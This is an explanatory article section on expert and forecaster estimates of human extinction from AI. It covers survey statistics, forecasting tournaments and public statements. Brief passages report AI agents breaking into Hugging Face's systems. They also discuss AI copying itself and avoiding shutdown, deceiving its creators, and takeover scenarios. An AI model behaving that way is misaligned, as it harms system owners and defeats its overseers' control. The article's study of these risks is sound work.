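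The surveys include two kinds of question about extinction. In the first, respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They assign probabilities totaling 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts has used this question in every round, and the median probability for "extremely bad" has been 5% each time.

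The second kind of question, which appears in the 2022 and 2023 results, asks directly for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Another version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023, a third version added "within the next 100 years" to the first. Each respondent saw one version, chosen at random. The averages are in Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), an earlier version of the 2025 paper.

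| Question | Median and mean, 2022 | Median and mean, 2023 | Answers, 2023 | Gave 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect | 5%, 14% | 5%, 9% | 2,704 | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 5%, 15.7% | 5%, 16.2% | 1,321 | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 10%, 20.5% | 10%, 19.4% | 661 | 51% |
| The same as the second row, within 100 years | Not asked | 5%, 14.4% | 655 | 41% |

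According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the three direct questions have fewer answers because AI Impacts split the respondents between them, not because most people skipped them, as critics have sometimes assumed. About 95% of the people who answered anything in 2023 answered one of the three.

Individual answers varied widely. When asked about AI's long-run effects, 58% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance, and about one in ten gave it at least 25%. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. More than half of the respondents who were pessimistic overall gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

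AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and late in 2025 it was still describing the results as "coming soon".

### How one survey produces two headlines

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers. A few very high answers can raise the mean a lot without changing the median.

If five researchers put the chance of extinction at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 15.2%. Someone who wants to play down the risk can truthfully report that the typical researcher puts it at 5%, or that three in five say 5% or less, while someone who wants to stress it can truthfully report an average of 15%, or that two in five see at least a one-in-ten chance. If the most worried researcher had said 90%, the mean would have risen to 21.2% and the median would still be 5%.

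The real answers have the same shape. On the first direct question in 2023, the median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and 47% gave 10% or more. A newspaper could accurately report any one of these figures, but its readers would get very different impressions depending on which one it chose.

The median is better for describing what a typical researcher thinks. The mean is useful to someone who considers all five researchers equally likely to be right and has no other information. That person should put the chance at 15.2%, because the 60% answer might be correct. But researchers often aren't equally likely to be right, and a careless answer of 60% would move the mean as much as a carefully argued one. Neither number means that researchers agree. With answers spread this widely, "AI researchers think the risk is 5%" is a poor guide to what any one researcher thinks.

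### Why researchers disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety, what objections they had, and how they reacted to particular arguments.

The respondents tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that people may be unable to control. Narayanan and Kapoor hold roughly the first view, and Yudkowsky and Soares the second. Even so, 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

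Many respondents didn't know the arguments about AI risk well. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which is central to the argument that AI could take over. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts. Field concludes that better explanations of the basic ideas might narrow the disagreement.

That is one possible explanation. Another is that people who already worry about AI may read more about AI safety, while those who find the subject implausible don't. A survey taken at one moment can't show which is right. Someone can also know a concept very well and still reject how others use it, as Thorstad does with instrumental convergence. With 111 participants, the size of the pattern is also uncertain.

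The AI Impacts data suggest that familiarity matters, but perhaps less than Field's result implies. Respondents who had thought more about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave somewhat higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, but those who had thought about the subject only a little or very little still had a median of 5%. So lack of familiarity doesn't by itself make researchers dismiss the risk, although someone who can't remember thinking about the question is unlikely to have given a considered answer.

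### The people who didn't reply

In 2023, 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts reached didn't take its survey. If they were less worried than those who did, the results exaggerate the field's concern. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who don't care much about AI risk may never have opened the survey.

Suppose the five invented answers came from a survey of seven researchers, and the other two didn't reply because they were uninterested but would have said 0%. The median of all seven would be 1% instead of 5%. The mean would fall proportionally less, from 15.2% to 10.9%.

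AI Impacts took steps to prevent this. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Human extinction first came up on the third page of questions. Only about 15% of the people who looked at any questions left without answering, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up.

This was a big improvement on some earlier surveys. In 2012 and 2013, for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Müller surveyed four groups of experts, including the 100 most cited researchers in the field. Their letter to those researchers said the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*, which gave anyone who thought the subject silly a good reason not to reply. Bostrom and Müller themselves warned that the results would reflect researchers' real views only if nearly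 everyone replied.

AI Impacts also looked up information about people who hadn't replied to its 2023 survey. Women were about two-thirds as likely as the average researcher to take part, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. But women were only about a tenth of the people invited, so this can't have changed the overall result much. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to reply, and those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment than others, so their lower response rate probably made the results look slightly less worrying.

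These checks can detect differences between men and women or between regions, but not whether researchers who worry about AI were more likely to respond than otherwise similar colleagues. The best evidence on that is the 5% median among respondents who had barely thought about the subject, since they are unlikely to have replied out of concern about extinction.

Still, a modest difference between respondents and non-respondents would be enough to change the median. Among respondents, 58% gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5%. If only 48% of non-respondents would have done so, the median for the whole group would fall just below 5%. The finding that a large minority is seriously worried is harder to overturn. Even if non-respondents were only half as likely as respondents to give 10% or more, about 22% of all the researchers invited would still have done so.

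The UCL survey is more exposed to this problem. AI Impacts puts its response rate at 4% and says that the researchers weren't transparent about how they chose whom to invite, reported no effort to measure the effect of non-response, and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts isn't a neutral judge, because it is defending its own work. But with a response rate of 4%, the answers could easily be unrepresentative in either direction, so the UCL survey isn't the more reliable of the two just because it is larger.

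### Who counts as an expert

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues to take its surveys. They know how AI systems work, but whether everyone dies also depends on biological weapons, military command and how governments respond to disasters, and a specialist in computer vision may know nothing about these. Publishing at a top conference doesn't show skill at forecasting either, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody is an expert on human extinction from AI in the way a cardiologist is an expert on heart attacks, because there are no past cases to learn from.

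A narrower definition of "expert" would create other problems. People who study existential risk for a living know the arguments best, but many chose that work because they were already worried. Inviting only the most senior researchers would exclude many who build the newest systems. In the 2023 survey, at least, seniority made little difference to answers about extremely bad outcomes.

How people come to take part makes a much bigger difference. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question. The average answer before the event was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. The Harvard question differed slightly and came more than two years later, but the main reason for the gap is probably that people who attend an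 event on AI risk are unusually likely to think AI might destroy humanity. A survey that spreads through social media or a mailing list could have the same problem without anyone noticing.

Different academic communities also answer differently, though they have rarely received the same question. Grace and colleagues list several examples:

- In 2019 another team asked researchers from NeurIPS and ICML about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, with the same five outcomes. The median for "extremely bad" was 2%, from 524 participants.
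- In 2022, 36% of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.
- In 2023, 72% of 216 computer science professors were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI would end up, and 17% were pessimistic.

The 2019 result is the strongest challenge to AI Impacts' findings because it came from the same two conferences. It is consistent with many researchers seeing a real risk, but it suggests that the 5% figure is less stable than three AI Impacts surveys in a row make it look. The linguists' answers are harder to compare, because a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war could leave billions of survivors, and someone can find a catastrophe plausible and still give it a probability of 1%.

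AI Impacts checked whether its choice of venues affected the results. When it expanded from two venues to six in 2023, researchers from the original two gave answers very similar to the full group's. It also compared respondents in industry with those in academia, and those who had studied in the United States, Europe and Asia. The median estimate was at least 5% in each of these groups, so one region or sector is unlikely to explain the result. But all six venues publish AI research, so the comparison can't show what virologists, economists or nuclear strategists would say.

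### Extinction and disempowerment in one question

The direct questions combine human extinction with a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A respondent who expects AI systems to run the world while people live in comfort could therefore give the same answer, such as 40%, as one who expects everyone to die.

AI Impacts deliberately chose the wider wording to cover any outcome that would effectively end humanity's role in the world, whether or not everyone died. That is reasonable for studying existential risk, but it means readers cannot take the 5% median as researchers' estimate of human extinction.

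The question about long-run effects doesn't solve this, because it gives human extinction only as an example of an "extremely bad" effect. Respondents may have had a permanent dictatorship or a collapse of civilisation in mind. Grace and colleagues suggest that most were thinking of extinction or severe disempowerment, because the medians are close to those for the direct questions. Even if that is right, the answers still don't separate extinction from disempowerment.

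AI Impacts lists this among the survey's main limitations. Its *FAQ* says there is some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability, since some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their comments and AI researchers often seem more worried about things other than extinction. AI Impacts has not tested this, but it could do so fairly easily by asking one random group about extinction alone and another about disempowerment with survivors, just as it already varies the rest of the wording.

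The gap between the surveys and official reports is smaller than it first appears. Researchers have given probabilities for a category of outcomes that includes both extinction and permanent loss of control, so an official report that discusses permanent loss of control covers part of that category. Estimates for extinction alone can be much lower. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, gave a median probability of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100.

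### How the wording changes the answers

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported another objection to the AI Impacts survey. Some AI researchers thought that the way it framed its questions, and its funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, had biased the results towards alarm. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its supporters consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. The funders included Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith wrote his report on power-seeking AI.

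AI Impacts replies that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so it has little reason to please any particular funder. It also spent about $100,000 paying participants, which should have attracted more people not already interested in AI risk. The questions are public, so critics can judge the wording. Half of the respondents had to consider everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

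The wording of the question affects the answers, sometimes illogically. "Future AI advances" could cause anything that "human inability to control" AI could cause, so the question about future advances should get answers at least as high. In 2023 it got lower ones, with a mean of 16.2% against 19.4%. Given the number of respondents to each version, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Mentioning loss of control probably raises estimates by making a particular disaster easier to imagine.

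The time limit also made no difference to the median, which was 5% both for the next 100 years and with no limit. Either most respondents think any danger will come within a century, or they gave 5% as a rough way of saying "unlikely, but worth taking seriously".

People are bad at expressing very small probabilities. In an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were almost a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI researchers are more used to numbers than most graduates, but nobody has shown that they avoid this problem.

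AI Impacts doubts that many of its respondents said 5% when they meant something like 0.0001%. Someone with a tiny number in mind would more naturally enter 0% or 1%, and many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more, which can't plausibly be meant as tiny numbers. Respondents who had thought most about the subject, and so had more chances to compare it with other unlikely events, gave slightly higher answers than the rest. These are good reasons to think that 5% isn't off by many orders of magnitude as a record of what respondents believe, though it could still be off by a factor of five.

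Forecasts of when AI would reach certain abilities were even more sensitive to the wording of the question. In 2023, some respondents gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Others, asked about every occupation instead of every task, gave an even chance by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close together, but they are almost 70 years apart.

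The forecasts also shifted quickly. The 2022 survey gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2060, and little more than a year later the date was 2047. Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many poor guesses can be surprisingly accurate, but this works only when some are too high and others too low. The two averages can't both be close to the truth, so individual researchers' errors don't reliably cancel out. Researchers could also share a mistake about extinction, and the survey can't show whether their 5% estimate is too high or too low.

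## Forecasting tournaments and structured debates

People who answer a survey usually give a probability in a minute or two and never have to defend it. Participants in forecasting studies spend hours or weeks on their answers, write down their reasons, read other people's, and revise. Some also have a measured track record from earlier tournaments. Superforecasters have the best records, but they earned them mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within about two years, and nobody knows how much of that skill carries over to forecasts about 2100.

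### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest such study of extinction ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered superforecasting, asked 169 people to forecast dangers from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Bridget Williams, in a write-up with the Institute, counts 89 superforecasters, which leaves 80 experts. The experts included AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students in synthetic biology and existential risk researchers at think tanks.

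Participants made their own forecasts and then refined them in teams, over four stages. Each team wrote a summary of its main arguments. The organisers paid bonuses for explanations that persuaded others. For questions about the years after 2030, they also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say.

The median forecasts for 2100 differed widely, most of all on AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the figures for AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives those for all causes.

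| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% (AI experts) |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% (all experts) |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% (all experts) |

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity. Its definition of extinction included a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, which made it slightly broader than the strict definition. Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, it didn't count outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered. The AI experts' 3% is therefore much closer to an estimate of extinction than the 5% median in those surveys. Because different people answered, the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how likely researchers think disempowerment is.

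Many of the arguments for a low probability of extinction were about how hard it would be to kill everyone. About two million people live in the Sahara, and perhaps ten thousand people belong to tribes with no contact with the outside world. Skeptics argued that an AI system fighting for control would have as little reason to hunt them down as to exterminate raccoons. Those who thought extinction was more likely answered that nobody can list in advance the weapons a far more capable system might invent, and that armies and companies would hand over control of critical systems because AI would run them better.

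The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe this century, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The organisers also asked superforecasters and experts how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, and both groups gave the largest share to reducing risks from AI.

### Why months of argument changed few minds

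The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would produce a shared estimate, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the two groups didn't converge. This is odd if both groups were only weighing evidence, since learning that many intelligent people disagree with you is a reason to adjust your estimate a little.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no result will soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried everyone else was, and made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. A more charitable explanation for the difference in forecasts is that these believers expect the danger to come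 from systems much more capable than today's.

The format may also have been at fault. Participants who commented on the Institute's announcement describe teams of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames, hastily written notes, and waits of more than a week for a reply. One of them spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. Another commenter cites dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, which means many of the experts missed the later discussions.

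The Institute warned in its full report that the experts who signed up weren't representative of their fields. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many AI experts may have arrived with a settled view of extinction, and their 3% median may be higher than a representative group would have given.

### A longer debate with fewer people

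The Institute ran a smaller debate in April and May 2023 to find out whether a better one would help, and published the results in 2024. It recruited eleven sceptics from the tournament, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. Nine were superforecasters. It also recruited eleven concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested or approved many of these concerned participants.

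Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's views. The sceptics read background material and questioned AI risk experts, including one from Google DeepMind. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the typical concerned participant.

They were forecasting an "existential catastrophe", defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This is much narrower than the usual definition, which also includes futures where people live comfortably but have no power. One concerned participant lowered an estimate for this reason, after coming to think it more likely that AI would take over but people would survive.

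Over two months, the sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to recent AI progress. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators had begun to pay attention.

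Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could describe the other's best arguments much as the other side did, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason they disagreed. The two sides also disagreed when the question included catastrophes with survivors. The median forecast that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period this century was 32% among the concerned and 1% among the sceptics.

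The two sides also agreed that AI would become very capable. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned gave 88%. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

Over a thousand years, the groups' forecasts were much closer. The concerned group put the chance of a very bad outcome at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. But "very bad" outcomes included a halving of the population and widespread misery, so the similar forecasts don't mean the groups agreed about extinction.

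The forecasts reflected different starting points. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. Concerned participants began from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Neither starting point is obviously wrong, and after two months of discussion the participants still hadn't established which one fits AI better.

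Many sceptics still thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Even a forecast a hundred times lower than someone else's need not mean that governments should ignore the subject.

### Events that would change their minds

The participants also looked for "cruxes", events that could happen by 2030 and would change their forecasts. A useful crux has to be reasonably likely as well as informative. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. The sceptic's estimate would rise to 3.37% if the event happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. Weighted by their chances, the two estimates have to average 1%, because someone who expected to end up higher on average should already have a higher estimate.

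By the same logic, a committed sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will ever raise that estimate to 1%.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations rather than theory. If years passed without one, the concerned participants would become somewhat less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants.

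Most of the other leading cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned group would respond most to developments in alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics would respond to new lethal technologies and to AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Both groups would also learn a lot if their own peers changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Following peers in this way could be a sensible response to informed opinion, but it could also keep a whole group wrong for a long time.

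By late 2026, some of this had partly happened. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems gave sceptics a real example of the behaviour they had asked to see. It is less clear that the agents were seeking power, because they were working on cybersecurity tasks, which can closely resemble breaking into real systems. The incident also falls short of the METR crux, which requires a system to keep itself running and avoid shutdown. For the concerned, it is evidence that alignment methods were still unreliable. The questions about lethal technologies and alignment research remain open until 2030.

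Even then, the two sides may not agree on what happened. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether the METR crux would require a system to break into secure computing clusters or only to restart copies of itself automatically, which is far easier. Rosenberg and colleagues expected a related problem if participants were told that an AI system had resisted being shut down. A concerned participant might picture it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might picture a harmless technicality.

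### How the forecasts of AI progress turned out

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on 38 of them, including four on AI. Three were about standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was about AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

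| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Expecting rapid change helped the experts with AI but made them too optimistic about green technology. For example, their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the real cost was $7.50.

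The Institute has since set up a standing panel to track opinion as AI develops. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and what effects it will have. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included 97 research staff from policy think tanks and 60 economists, so the panel has a wider range of knowledge than a survey of people who publish at machine-learning conferences.

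Repeated questions also show when forecasters change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that in June 2026 the panel returned to a question from its first round about AI's effect on society by 2040. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers an earlier round on whether AI could speed up its own development, the mechanism behind Good's intelligence explosion.

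Many of the panel's forecasts were soon out of date. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Most panellists expected a lower score, but the actual score reached 94% by September. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

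The forecasts were furthest off in research mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about how fluids flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

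Todd has argued for years that advanced AI could come soon and chose which forecasts to discuss, so the article isn't neutral. But it includes Todd's own wrong forecasts, and the Institute's scoring of the 2022 tournament supports the same conclusion. Todd also says forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. People who expected AI's abilities to improve slowly were wrong, but the economy has responded slowly so far, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would predict.

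### Does a poor forecast of AI progress mean a poor forecast of extinction?

The superforecasters' other errors are some reason to doubt their estimates of extinction risk, but they don't prove those estimates wrong. Some tournament teams argued for low estimates because they thought current methods would never lead to AI as capable as people, or because earlier predictions about AI had not come true on time. Those reasons are much weaker now, and any estimate that relied on them should go up.

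After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The starting figures differ from those given earlier because only some participants answered. Even with that assumption, the experts' median was six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times before.

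The 2023 debate gives the same impression. Its sceptics already thought very powerful AI was 90% likely this century, but still put the chance of existential catastrophe at about one in a thousand. Their estimate was low mainly because of their views on how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well people would respond, and an AI's score on a mathematics test has little bearing on either.

Speed could still matter more than these figures suggest. If general AI arrives in the 2020s rather than in 2069, there will be less time to prepare and decades more before 2100 in which something could go wrong. A forecaster recently badly surprised by AI also has reason to be less sure about the rest of the argument. Both are reasons for the sceptics to raise their estimates, but neither shows that the concerned group's 20% is right.

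The most direct test is whether people who forecast the near future well also shared a view of the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their beliefs about long-term risks. The test isn't very powerful, because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events or slow trends, and participants did no better on them than a simple rule that assumes nothing will change. That rule would predict human survival every year, even in a year when humans went extinct.

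More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. If he has, that would be further evidence against the superforecasters' view of AI progress, but it wouldn't show what such a system will do to people.

### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

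A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one person puts extinction by 2100 at 20% and another at 0.12%. If humanity survives, the first scores 0.04 and the second about 0.000001, so the second does much better. The first would do better if humanity died out, scoring 0.64 against almost 1, but no one would be alive to compare the scores.

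If the real chance were 20%, the worried forecaster would have the better average score, 0.16 against about 0.20. That advantage comes entirely from the case in which everyone is dead. Survivors will only see results that favour the lowest forecast, whatever the risk was. For the same reason, humanity's survival so far can't show that people who predicted danger were foolish, although a long run without near misses would be some evidence against their predictions.

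Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned before the tournament that the usual methods suit this subject badly, because feedback is slow and good early signs of what will happen are hard to find. Reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's answers, was an attempt to get around this, since organisers can check those predictions straight away. The method works reasonably well on questions whose answers later become known, but on extinction it can only reward agreement with the other forecasters, who could all be wrong.

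In the 2022 tournament, the people with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well someone predicts other participants' forecasts, also gave lower estimates of extinction risk. This may not support the sceptics, because superforecasters did better mainly at predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may have scored better because they knew one another's habits.

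Better forecasters won't remove the difficulty either. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Researchers are still working out how quickly that skill declines on less ordinary questions, such as what would follow if some other event happened first, and they can measure this only on questions whose answers eventually become known.

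Some researchers would therefore replace the single number with a range. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die with a star on one side, no star on two, and three sides that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six, and imagining rolls doesn't narrow the range. Forecasts of extinction are similar, except that nobody knows how many sides the die has. Whether numbers this uncertain should guide policy is a separate dispute. The figures of 0.38% and 3% are best read as summaries of what two groups of thoughtful people believed in 2022, before most of them had seen ChatGPT.

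## Public statements by scientists and company staff

Survey respondents and tournament forecasters mostly answered anonymously, whereas people who sign an open letter attach their names and jobs to its claim. A letter therefore shows what particular people are willing to say in public. It is much weaker evidence of what the average researcher believes, and even weaker evidence of how likely extinction is.

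### The one-sentence statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Complex's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Warn That Minimizing ‘Risk of Extinction From AI’* reported more than 300 signatories at the launch. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but none from Meta did.

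The Center for AI Safety wrote in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk* that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts had such concerns. A researcher who privately fears extinction may keep quiet because colleagues seem to find the idea silly, and some of those colleagues may be keeping quiet for the same reason. A public list of names shows all of them that others share their concern.

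The organisers seem to have meant "extinction" literally. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director, Dan Hendrycks, included misinformation, malicious use and disempowerment among the immediate risks, and treated a threat to human existence as a further danger from future systems.

### Later joint statements

Chinese and Western scientists have issued four joint statements through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of small meetings of senior researchers. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, signed the first three statements, according to the signatory list in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Hinton and Bengio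 have also signed IDAIS statements.

At the Beijing meeting, the scientists warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity", a phrase that covers extinction without naming it. They also proposed red lines against developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* repeats these red lines. In Venice, the scientists added that companies should have to show their national authorities that a system won't cross such lines. The groups are too small to show what most Chinese researchers think, but their statements show that the concern extends beyond California.

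The Global Call for AI Red Lines took up the same idea in September 2025, with a much wider range of supporters. Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN Panel, announced it at the UN General Assembly. According to Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines*, the initial signatories were 200 prominent politicians and scientists, including ten Nobel laureates. Some signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026 but didn't specify what the limits should be. The text doesn't use the word "extinction", but it lists dangers including engineered pandemics and large-scale disinformation, and says it will become "increasingly difficult to exert meaningful human control".

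A month later, the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, launched the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. The preamble lists "potential human extinction" last among its concerns, after economic obsolescence, disempowerment and losses of freedom, dignity and control. The call for a ban does not mention extinction. SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities as signatories at launch, including Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

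In July 2026, employees of AI companies issued a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They think AI that automates AI research could push progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They want the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools that a slowdown would need, though they don't ask for a slowdown itself. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed. The number of signatories later reached 1,171, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

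| Statement | Date | Signatories | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk | May 2023 | More than 300 at launch, mostly scientists and company leaders | Named in the statement itself |
| IDAIS statements | 2023 to 2025 | Small groups of Chinese and Western scientists | "Existential risks" in the Beijing statement |
| Red Lines | September 2025 | 200 politicians and scientists at launch | Not named |
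| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | More than 700 at launch, later over 50,000 | Named only in the preamble |
| Pacing the Frontier | July 2026 | 1,171 employees of AI companies | Not named |

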